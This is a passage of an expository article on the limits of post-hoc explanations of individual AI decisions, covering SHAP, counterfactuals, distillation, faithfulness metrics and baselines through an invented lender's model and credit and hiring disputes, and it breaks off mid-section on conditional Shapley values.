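# The limits of feature attribution, counterfactual explanations and distillation as explanations of individual AI decisions

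## Individual decisions, the people who ask about them, and three ways to explain

Banks, employers and hospitals use models trained on past cases to help them decide whom to lend to, which applicant to call or which patient to examine first. Such a model takes in facts about a person, called features (such as savings, age or blood pressure), and outputs a number, called the score. It is often hard to follow how the model gets from the features to the score. A modern credit model may add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and nobody can read through that sum and say why it came to 0.4 rather than 0.6. People whom a bank turns down still ask why, and so do loan officers, doctors and supervisors.

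The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to explain why AI systems make the decisions they do. Much of its work is post-hoc, meaning that it explains models after training that were not designed to be readable. Three post-hoc techniques offer explanations of a single decision. Feature attribution scores each input's contribution, a counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the outcome, and distillation trains a simpler model to imitate the original. Their usefulness depends on who is asking, what that person can see of the model, and what they mean by "why".

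### Provider, deployer and affected person

The EU's AI Act gives useful names to the parties. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The affected person is the person the deployer makes a decision about. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. In medicine, the roles usually fall to different people. As Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a doctor who uses a purchased model to predict heart disease could be a deployer. The patient is the affected person.

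The provider, the deployer and the affected person have very different access to the model. The provider has the model itself and can run it on any number of invented cases. A deployer that has bought the system may see only a score for each real case and whatever documentation the provider supplied. The affected person usually learns the decision and sometimes the score, but only for one case.

The dispute behind *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), shows how this affects the person being scored. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives its business partners the probability that a consumer will, for instance, repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called "OQ" in the court papers, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were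 wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it claimed trade secrecy for the elements that went into the calculation and for their weights. The lender could not help either, because a company that receives such a score generally does not have the information behind it.

A similar arrangement is in dispute in American hiring. On 20 January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose platform ranks candidates for large employers. They allege that it secretly scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge* reports that one of them, Erin Kistler, has nearly twenty years of experience in product management and got no interview for the senior PayPal roles she applied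 for through the platform. Eightfold disputes the allegations. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs quotes its spokesperson as saying that the systems use only information that candidates provide or employers share. The case was still pending in late February 2026. If the plaintiffs are right about the secrecy, rejected applicants know even less than OQ, who at least had her score.

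### A score is not yet a decision

A model produces a score, and an organisation turns that score into a decision, either by applying a threshold or by having a person decide. If a model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.4, a bank that lends at 0.5 and above refuses the loan, and a bank that lends at 0.35 and above grants it. A loan officer who reads the file may do either.

If the decision threshold is 0.5, a fall in the score from 0.9 to 0.6 does not change the decision, but a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses it. An account of what raised or lowered the score therefore does not necessarily explain why the bank refused the loan. It also leaves out anything that affected the decision after the model had finished, such as a fixed limit on the loan or the officer's own judgement.

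SCHUFA relied on this distinction, arguing that it only supplied information and that its partners made the actual decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU held that where a score plays such a determining role, producing it already counts as a decision under EU data protection law. Otherwise only the bank would have a duty to hand over the information, which the agency has and the bank does not. The Eightfold complaint describes a similar situation, in which low-ranked candidates are often eliminated before any human looks at their application. Whatever the legal duties, anyone judging an explanation needs to distinguish the score from the decision, even where the score nearly always settles the decision, because a technique may explain the score well and the decision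 badly.

### Five questions in one word

An explanation is an answer to a why-question, on the definition that Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts. That is a sensible place to start, but "why did you refuse me?" is several questions at once:

- Which inputs moved the score?
- What would have changed the outcome?
- What general rule does the model follow?
- Was the decision correct?
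- Was it lawful?

Designers of AI products have run into the difference between an input that moves the score and one that changes the outcome. *Questioning the AI* (2020) reports interviews with practitioners about what users want to know. The practitioners said that people tend to ask for a reason when something surprises them. Users then often want to know why the result they expected didn't happen, but the available tools mostly explained why the actual result did. One practitioner had used LIME, a tool that rates the importance of each input to a black-box model. It attributed a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done any better, which the list of important inputs did not show.

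Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, match explanation techniques to the questions people ask. They match feature importance to "why" and counterfactuals to "how to be that", the question of someone who wants a different result next time. For a person seeking recourse, meaning steps that would get her a better decision, they advise focusing on minimal changes or on changes she can make.

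A question about the general rule covers more than one case. A supervisor may want to know how the model treats everybody with a second loan, and an applicant may want to know whether her neighbour would have received the same answer. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) distinguishes questions about a model, questions about a single decision, and questions about the world that produced the data. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world in that scheme. The list above does not include it, and a breakdown of one applicant's score cannot answer it.

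Whether a decision was correct is a separate question from how the model reached it. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) separates "why" from "why should", and a post-hoc technique addresses only the first, because it describes what the model did with its inputs. OQ complained that some of SCHUFA's entries were wrong. A good explanation might usefully show that one of those entries had lowered her score, but it could not show that the entry was false. Even if every entry were true, the refusal might still be a mistake, because the lender was trying to predict whether she would repay. Once a lender refuses, it never finds out whether that prediction was right. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) makes an accurate prediction one of the conditions of a successful explanation, along with an explainer that is faithful to the model and a user who understands the result.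 It warns that users may accept an explanation of a wrong prediction without noticing the error.

Lawfulness depends on even more factors outside the model. The Eightfold plaintiffs complain that they received no notice, gave no consent and had no way to dispute a score. Publishing a perfect breakdown of every score would not change the merits of those complaints. An explanation can supply evidence in a legal dispute, for instance that a forbidden feature influenced a score, but it cannot determine whether the decision was lawful.

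Post-hoc techniques can therefore answer at most the first three questions on the list. They may answer fewer, because a technique can also fail at the question it is meant to answer if its explanation is not faithful to the model's behaviour on the case.

### Three techniques, and the alternative

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in one score, relative to a baseline. The baseline is the case or population that the method compares with the explained case. The widely used method SHAP calculates these shares with Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

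A *counterfactual explanation* presents a case close to the real one but with a different outcome. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000 and apply again.

*Distillation*, when used for explanation, trains a simpler model, the surrogate, on the original model's answers. People then read the surrogate, which may be a short list of rules, as an account of what the original does.

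Attribution is thus meant to show which inputs moved the score, the counterfactual what would have changed the outcome, and the surrogate the general rule. In practice, attribution seems to be the default. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and found that 70.6% had used some form of attribution, across 16 techniques. The most common reasons for choosing a method were ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%), while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small and limited to people who already work with explanations, so it cannot represent every bank and hospital. Still, the answers suggest that people often choose the technique first, and that this choice determines which question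 the explanation answers.

All three techniques explain an existing model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, often called a glass-box model. A simple example is a scorecard that adds points for savings and subtracts points for each existing loan. Such a model is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that might fail to match it, though its predictions can still be wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the survey, has long argued that high-stakes decisions call for models of this kind. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer readable models where they are feasible, but add that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern systems, including large language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. That is a good reason to use post-hoc explanation on a language model, but a much weaker one for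 a credit model with ten features, where a readable alternative is at least worth trying.

### An invented lender

Real models are too large for anyone to check an explanation by hand, so the example here is a very small one. An invented lender scores applicants on two yes/no features, whether they have savings and whether they have another loan, and approves those who score 0.5 or more. Its last 1,000 applicants fall into four groups.

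| Savings | Another loan | Score | Decision | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.9 | Approve | 600 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | Refuse | 300 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | Refuse | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 | Approve | 50 |

The applicant who wants an explanation has another loan and no savings. Her score is 0.4, and the lender refuses her. Anyone who has the table can see the whole model and check any explanation against it, but the applicant has at most one row.

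The table is deliberately odd. Savings raise the score of people who have another loan and lower the score of people who don't. The effect of one feature depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction, and here it is strong enough to reverse the direction of the effect. Explanations tend to go wrong where features interact, and a strong interaction makes the errors visible in a model of four rows.

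No sensible credit officer would defend a rule that counts savings against people who have no other loan, and many real credit models rule this out, usually with a monotonicity constraint. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines a score f as monotonic in a feature if f(a, r) ≤ f(b, r) whenever a ≤ b, where a and b are two values of that feature and r stands for all the other features, held fixed. For savings, this means that raising savings alone may never lower the score, whatever else is true of the applicant. The invented lender violates this constraint in its "no other loan" rows.

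Without a constraint, reversals can also occur with real data. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* notes that unconstrained versions of XGBoost, a popular program for building models out of decision trees, may learn interactions that imply a relationship in the wrong direction. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) uses a public credit dataset that counts late payments by length (30–59 days, 60–89 days, 90 days or more), and warns that without the right constraint, customers with longer arrears could get a better score.

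Preventing these reversals appears to reduce accuracy only slightly, especially for big lenders. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained tree-based default models with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries, and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constraints lowered AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets, and the higher losses came from smaller datasets with constraints on many features. However, a monotonicity constraint still allows milder interactions. For example, savings could raise the score a great deal for people with another loan and hardly at all for everyone else.

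## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a model

An explanation of a decision is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves on that case. Most uses of explanations depend on this. If a doctor wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, an explanation that names evidence the model ignored is worse than no explanation. A developer who trusts such an explanation may fix the wrong fault. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives both examples and shows that researchers who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether a particular explanation meets it.

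### Faithful, plausible, stable and informative

People easily confuse faithfulness with other good properties of an explanation. The example of the invented lender, which refused an applicant who had another loan and no savings, helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income is too low. The explanation is plausible because lenders often refuse people for that reason, but it is unfaithful because the lender's model has no income feature. Another applicant, who has savings and no other loan, scores 0.3. The same application without savings would have scored 0.9, so the lender could truthfully tell him that his savings counted against him. That explanation would be faithful, even though hardly anyone would believe it.

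An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar cases. "Savings would have raised your score" is faithful for the first applicant, whose score would have gone from 0.4 to 0.6. It is false for someone who differs from her only in having no other loan, because savings would lower that person's score from 0.9 to 0.3. The explanation is therefore faithful to her case but not stable. An explanation can also be stable but unfaithful, as when a lender tells every applicant that their income is too low even though income affected none of the decisions.

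The lender could also tell her that it refused her because she scored 0.4. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls this the tautological explanation. It is perfectly faithful because it depends on the model, is specific to her case and is not made up, but it is useless to her because she already knew the score. Telling her instead that she would have been approved with savings is informative because she learns about another row of the table, even though the lesson about savings is not stable.

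An explanation could have all four properties and still give a poor picture of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) distinguishes checking a model's predictions against real outcomes from checking an explanation against the model, and argues that neither shows that the model works the way the real phenomenon does. For example, a faithful account of the lender's strange savings rule is not evidence that savings cause people to default.

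### Behaviour and internal computation

The phrase "how the model behaves" can refer to the scores it outputs or to the steps by which it computes them. Two different programs could produce the lender's table. One looks up whether the applicant has another loan, then whether she has savings, and reads off the score. The other calculates

0.9 − 0.6S − 0.5L + 0.8SL

where S is 1 for an applicant with savings and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 for an applicant with another loan and 0 otherwise. The two programs give the same four scores. "The model checks for another loan first" is true of the lookup program and false of the formula, but nobody could discover this by feeding in applications and reading the scores.

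Shanklin and colleagues note that someone might call an explanation faithful if the model's computation runs through the features it names, or if removing those features lowers the score. All eight criteria they analyse use only scores. Scores are usually enough for a refused applicant, who wants to know how the lender treats applications. An engineer looking for a bug may need to know the model's internal steps, as may anyone checking whether a language model's written account of its reasoning matches what it computed.

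### Measuring faithfulness by removing features

Most behavioural tests involve changing features and recording how a score changes. The tester first defines this score, s, so that it is higher when the model more strongly supports the decision being explained. For a refusal by the invented lender, s can be 1 minus the lender's score, so s is 0.6 for the refused applicant. Let x be her application and R the set of features that an explanation names as important.

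To measure *comprehensiveness*, the tester removes the named features and leaves the rest:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

If the model really depended on those features, support for the decision should fall a long way, so a high value is good. To measure *sufficiency*, the tester does the opposite and keeps only the named features:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A low value is good here, despite the name, because it means the named features support the decision almost as well as the whole application did. Shanklin and colleagues trace both measures to a 2020 benchmark for language models, in which R is a set of words from a text.

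Suppose "removing" a feature means switching it to its opposite, and the explanation names the applicant's other loan. Without that loan she would score 0.9, so support for refusal would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.5. If she had the loan but also had savings, she would score 0.6, so support would fall to 0.4, giving a sufficiency of 0.2. Naming her lack of savings instead gives a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.5. Naming the loan is better on both measures because its comprehensiveness is higher and its sufficiency is lower.

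Both measures need a fixed set of important features, but an attribution method ranks every feature. A *deletion curve* tests the ranking. The tester removes the top-ranked feature, then the next one as well, and so on, and plots the score after each removal. A steep early fall is evidence that the ranking put the right features first. For an *insertion curve*, the tester starts from a blank or blurred input and plots the score while restoring the features in the same order.

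*Infidelity* measures how accurately an attribution's values predict the change in the model's score when the features change. The tester changes the features at random many times and averages the squared differences between the predicted and actual changes in score, so zero means that every prediction was exact.

The result depends on which changes the tester tries. For the refused applicant, removing the loan raises the lender's score by 0.5 and adding savings raises it by 0.2. An attribution with exactly these two numbers has zero infidelity if the tester changes only one feature at a time. But it predicts that making both changes together would raise the score by 0.7, to an impossible 1.1, when the score actually falls by 0.1, to 0.3, so the error is 0.8. If the tester tries each change alone and both together equally often, infidelity is 0.8 squared divided by 3, or about 0.21.

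### Something has to stand in for a removed feature

A model like the lender's needs a value for every feature, so a tester who removes one value has to replace it with another. Switching a value to its opposite only works for yes/no features. The tester could instead borrow values from an approved applicant, but the lender approves two kinds of applicant, and the test results depend on which kind the tester borrows from.

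If the stand-in is an applicant from the larger group, with no savings and no other loan, removing the refused applicant's loan raises her score to 0.9. Removing her lack of savings does nothing, because the stand-in has no savings either. If the stand-in is from the smaller group, with savings and another loan, removing the loan does nothing and removing the lack of savings raises her score to 0.6. So the choice of stand-in determines whether an explanation that names the loan or one that names savings scores higher on comprehensiveness, even though the applicant and model are the same.

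Replacing values can also create cases unlike any in the training data. Suppose the lender adds a third feature, the monthly repayment on other loans. If a tester changes "another loan" to "no" but leaves the repayment at $300, the result is an applicant who pays $300 a month on a loan she doesn't have. The model's score for her may have little to do with how it treats real people. Deleting words from a sentence or blanking out part of a photograph can cause the same problem.

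Günther and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two features are always equal in the real data. The most widely used form of SHAP also depends on the model's scores for inputs where the two features differ. Someone could therefore change the SHAP values by changing those scores, without altering the model's prediction for any real case.

### Three criteria, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues show that the criteria can disagree even without measurement error, so better technique cannot remove every such disagreement. They construct a model with four features. In the case being explained, all four are present and the model's score is 20. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

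| Attribution to features 1, 2, 3, 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion. The attribution in the top row has zero infidelity because it matches the effect of removing each feature on its own. But features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing without the other two. Keeping only that pair drops the score from 20 to 1, which is why the top row does so badly on sufficiency. The bottom row does so well on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves exactly that pair.

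Deletion curves order the rows differently again. Removing features in the top row's order takes the score from 20 to 8, 6, 0 and 0. Using the bottom row's order takes it from 20 to 18, 1, 0 and 0. The bottom row looks better after two removals, but the top row's scores are lower on average over the whole curve. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this example, so the disagreement doesn't depend on a perverse model like the invented lender's.

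Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that people have left incomplete. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a feature attribution doesn't come with a statement of what it is supposed to describe. It might be a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, a list of features the decision depends on, or a list of features that would be enough to produce the decision. The criteria for faithfulness measure different quantities, so someone has to choose among them rather than rely on better measurement to make them agree.

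They propose making that choice explicit and justifying it by the explanation's purpose. Whoever evaluates an explanation should state what it is taken to mean, which comparisons are relevant to that meaning, and how to combine the results. They try this on the notices in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of features, and reports the groups with the largest shares.

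A notice should help applicants see where they fell short, so the reference should be an approved applicant close to the threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. By the same reasoning, the invented lender should use the approved group that scores 0.6 rather than the one that scores 0.9, and so should name savings in its notice.

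Interactions between features are harder to explain. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilisation (the share of her available credit she is using) together add 4 to her risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would remove the full 4. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

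Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but not others. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither feature would be listed. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Their remedy improves on a bare claim of faithfulness because it gives an auditor something specific to dispute. It would work best if lenders had to commit to a criterion before they saw which explanations passed it. Otherwise they could choose the criterion that made their explanations look best.

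### Sanity checks

A much weaker requirement is that an explanation depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and checked whether the highlighting changed. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Some well-known methods produced much the same picture despite these changes. The pictures had looked convincing partly because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without a trained network.

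The sanity checks made it harder to defend an explanation by how it looks, but they only catch explanations that ignore the model. An explanation can change with the model and still be wrong about it. Later work added more demanding tests, then examined whether the tests themselves were reliable. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the supposedly important features from the data and retraining the model, so that it is familiar with the altered cases. But the retrained model is no longer the one that made the decision. Shanklin and colleagues recount that in 2020 Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to the faithfulness metrics for saliency maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same thing. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise observe that a method may pass one kind of test and fail another, and that no single test covers every aspect of faithfulness.

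Better computation does not seem to solve the problem either. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) reports fundamental limits on how reliably LIME and local Shapley values detect the features that matter in a particular case, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent.

### What an explanation rules out

The tautological explanation passes any reasonable test of faithfulness, yet the applicant learns nothing from it. Günther and colleagues set out to define what it lacks. They start from the set of all models that the applicant considers possible given what she knows, such as every decision tree, or every tree that reaches a decision after at most three questions. The models in this set that would have given her the score she received form the score-matching set. An explanation may then rule out some of these, because they would have produced a different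 explanation for her. The remaining models form the explanation-matching set.

An explanation is *trivial* if the two sets are identical, as they are for the tautological explanation and for one that the lender invents without looking at the model. A non-trivial explanation rules out at least one model, but the remaining models may still treat other applicants in any way. So Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* only if the explanation-matching set is less complex than the score-matching set.

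They measure complexity by a standard quantity from learning theory, Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of a set of models to fit random noise. Draw n cases at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Find the model in the set whose scores agree best with those labels, and record how well it does. Then average over many draws of cases and many coin tosses:

complexity = average of the maximum, over all models f in the set, of (1/n) × [σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)]

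where x₁ to xₙ are the cases and σ₁ to σₙ are their coin-toss labels. If the set can fit any labels whatsoever, then knowing that the lender's model belongs to it says nothing about how the lender treats other people. If an explanation lowers the complexity, some of those possibilities have gone.

Decision trees show why we need to distinguish non-trivial explanations from informative ones. A gradient explanation lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly. A tree's score is constant except where it jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero for this applicant rules out only the trees that jump exactly at her application, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before.

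The results cover four kinds of explanation. One of them, the anchor, is a rule that the explained case satisfies, such as "has another loan and earns under $30,000". Each anchor comes with its precision, which is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the explained case.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
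| Gradient | Any differentiable function; any polynomial; a nearly linear function with tiny, steep wiggles | Linear; a function with limited slope and curvature; a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth; an additive model built from such trees | A tree of limited depth; a function that is constant on each cell of a known grid |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
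| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual found by a local search | A tree of any depth; any continuous function | A tree of limited depth; a function with limited slope, if the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth; any continuous function |

The gradient results are not very surprising, because a gradient describes the model only very close to the case. SHAP has a similar limit, even though it draws on the model's scores across much of the data. A case's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with it. When features vary continuously, two randomly drawn applicants almost never share an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any labels on a random sample of other applicants and still produce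 the required SHAP values for this one. This is also true of additive models made of deep trees, even though SHAP correctly reports the contribution of each term in an additive model.

The invented lender is an easier case because its model has only four possible inputs, much like a known grid. SHAP values add up to the explained score minus the average score. The average over the lender's 1,000 applicants is 0.705, so the refused applicant's two values add up to 0.4 − 0.705 = −0.305. She can recover the average by subtracting this sum from her own score. If she also knows how many applicants are in each group, she can rule out every set of scores for the other three groups that would give a different average.

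An explanation can also be informative without a limit on the model if it guarantees something about a whole region of cases. An anchor with 100% precision guarantees that practically everyone covered by the rule gets the same decision. The closest possible counterfactual guarantees that every case nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision she did. In practice, counterfactual programs search for a nearby case with a different outcome but don't prove that it is the nearest, so they offer no such guarantee.

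Local stability can play a similar role. Günther and colleagues show that gradient explanations become informative for all differentiable functions with limited slope if the provider also guarantees a limit on how much the gradient varies within a stated distance of the case. Limiting the slope alone isn't enough.

### Does the worst case matter for a real model?

A natural objection is that a theorem about trees that can fit coin tosses may be irrelevant to a bank's model. That model is one particular tree ensemble, trained by a standard program on real repayment records, often with monotonicity constraints, so it can't treat other applicants in arbitrary ways.

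The objection is partly right. The theorems do not show that a given trained model is erratic, and the set of all trees is much larger than the set of models a bank could plausibly use. The theorems limit what a recipient can conclude from an explanation and a score, given what else she knows. If she knows only that the lender uses decision trees, she can't tell from her SHAP values that the trees are well behaved, even if they are. The lender can test this by running the model on any application it likes. This is a reason for lenders to disclose the constraints on their models along with explanations, since an explanation may be informative only to someone who knows those constraints. However, a bank would need a result about the set of models that a standard training program would produce from credit data, and Günther and colleagues do not prove one.

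Another limitation is that the definition is yes-or-no. Any reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small, so the positive results don't show that an explanation is useful, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient explanations are very informative for functions with zero curvature and uninformative when curvature is unlimited, but nobody has worked out how much curvature they can tolerate before they stop being useful in practice. Image classifiers with low curvature can be highly accurate, so a limit on curvature still allows complicated models.

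Günther and colleagues also respond to the complaint that an explanation of one decision should not have to reveal anything about others. They answer that explanation methods all probe the model on other cases, so an explanation necessarily restricts what the model can do there, and that one can only judge a method by looking across cases. This seems right for an auditor or a supervisor but is less convincing for the applicant. A counterfactual from a local search reveals the decision for one other application, which is negligible information about applicants in general. But if she could submit that application next month, it may be the only one she cares about. Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods, without extra guarantees, are hard to defend for auditing, regulation and high-risk uses. The theorems support this conclusion well for auditing, but they don't show that an uninformative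 explanation is worthless to the person who receives it.

### What practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 56% claimed to include experiments on faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to formally define what explainability involves, which makes it hard to know what many of those experiments were measuring.

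Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, most of whom had used feature attribution, suggests that people check explanations less consistently when they use the methods. Only 35.3% had evaluated their explanations with a clear quantitative metric, and 23.5%, or eight people, had not evaluated correctness at all. Five of those eight expected the explanations to be correct because the results matched their expectations, and the other three weren't sure. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of the two most common difficulties, reported by 44.1%. Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

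People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and about 70% of the respondents worked in academia. The most common way of checking correctness, which 44.1% had used, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility, so a credit expert would probably reject the true explanation that savings counted against an applicant, and might well accept the false one about low income.

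## What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, and the list alone doesn't show what the numbers describe. SHAP defines its numbers exactly, as shares of the difference between the score being explained and the average score. The invented lender's average score is 0.705 and the refused applicant scored 0.4, so SHAP divides the shortfall of 0.305 between her lack of savings and her other loan.

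### The Shapley value

The rule for dividing it comes from a 1953 paper on game theory by Lloyd Shapley. Suppose the players in a game join one at a time, and someone records how much their joint result rises as each one joins. A player's contribution may depend on who is already there, so the rule averages it over every possible order of joining. When the method explains a score, the players are the features:

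φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(B and i) − v(B)], summed over all M! orders

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, M is the number of features, B is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(B) is the expected score when only the features in B are known. The share φᵢ is the change in the expected score when feature i is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which the applicant's features can be revealed one at a time. In each order, the changes add up to the difference between the applicant's actual score and the expected score when no features are known, so the shares always add up to that difference.

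Two features can become known in two orders, and ten features in 3,628,800. Many of these orders repeat the same calculation, because v depends on which features are known, not their order. Ten features therefore have only 1,024 sets to score. Thirty features have more than a billion, so programs use a sample of the sets or shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

Shapley's rule appeals largely because it is the only one that satisfies a certain list of axioms. But the proof is about an abstract game in which v is already known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that turning a model into such a game is much less straightforward. As in the tests of faithfulness, someone has to decide what values to use for the unknown features.

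### One applicant and three baselines

One option is to fill the blanks from the whole applicant population. The known values come from the refused applicant, the missing ones come from each of the 1,000 applicants in turn, and v is the average of the resulting scores. Of the 1,000, 65% have no other loan and 90% have no savings, which gives four values:

- with nothing known, 0.705
- with only her lack of savings known, 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.725
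- with only her other loan known, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42
- with both known, 0.4

| Order | Change when savings are revealed | Change when the other loan is revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Savings first | +0.020 | −0.325 |
| Other loan first | −0.020 | −0.285 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.000 | −0.305 |

By this calculation, her other loan accounts for the whole shortfall. The lender could just as well fill in the missing values from a single approved applicant, and the formula would then give a different result.

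| Baseline | Baseline score | Savings | Other loan | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 0.705 | 0.000 | −0.305 | −0.305 |
| An approved applicant with neither savings nor another loan | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| An approved applicant with both | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

All three rows are correct. They come from the same method, model and applicant, but the first two point to the loan and the third points to savings. The second row applies if she asks why she did worse than most approved applicants, and the third applies if she asks why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour, who also has another loan.

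The population row is the average of 1,000 comparisons like those in the other two rows. For savings, 900 of them contribute zero. The 50 approved applicants who have savings and another loan contribute −0.2 each, and the 50 refused applicants who have savings and no other loan contribute +0.2 each. These cancel, so the zero doesn't mean the model ignored her savings.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution ought to change with its baseline, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. They therefore reject the common criticism that this dependence is a defect, and see a failure only when someone doesn't state the baseline or presents one choice as the only possible one. That seems right, but it leaves the affected person dependent on a lender that is free to choose the baseline and may never disclose it to her.

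A baseline also affects how to read the sign of an attribution. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, Chen and colleagues give the Shapley value against the population as

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the average value. Suppose a model adds two points for each year in a job and the average applicant has five years. Someone with eight years gets +6, someone with three gets −4, and someone with exactly five gets 0, although the model treats all of them by the same rule. The attribution measures how far a person's value departs from the baseline, in points.

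If a model adds two features, and someone has the same value for both, SHAP may still give the two features different shares. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as a breach of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend it in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, arguing that the value further from its average does more to make the case unusual, so it should get the larger share.

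Researchers who overlook this can draw false conclusions. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, identified 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model. A typical claim was that a feature has a positive effect on sales or satisfaction because its attribution was positive. In simulated data where the true effects were linear and known, the attributions often did not match even the direction of those effects. The job example shows one way this happens with SHAP, because more years always help but anyone with fewer than five gets a negative attribution.

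### What to do when features go together

The population calculation fixed the applicant's other loan and used the savings values of all 1,000 applicants, including those with no other loan. This is the *interventional* version of the Shapley value. The *conditional* version uses only applicants who share the fixed values, which here would be the 350 who have another loan.

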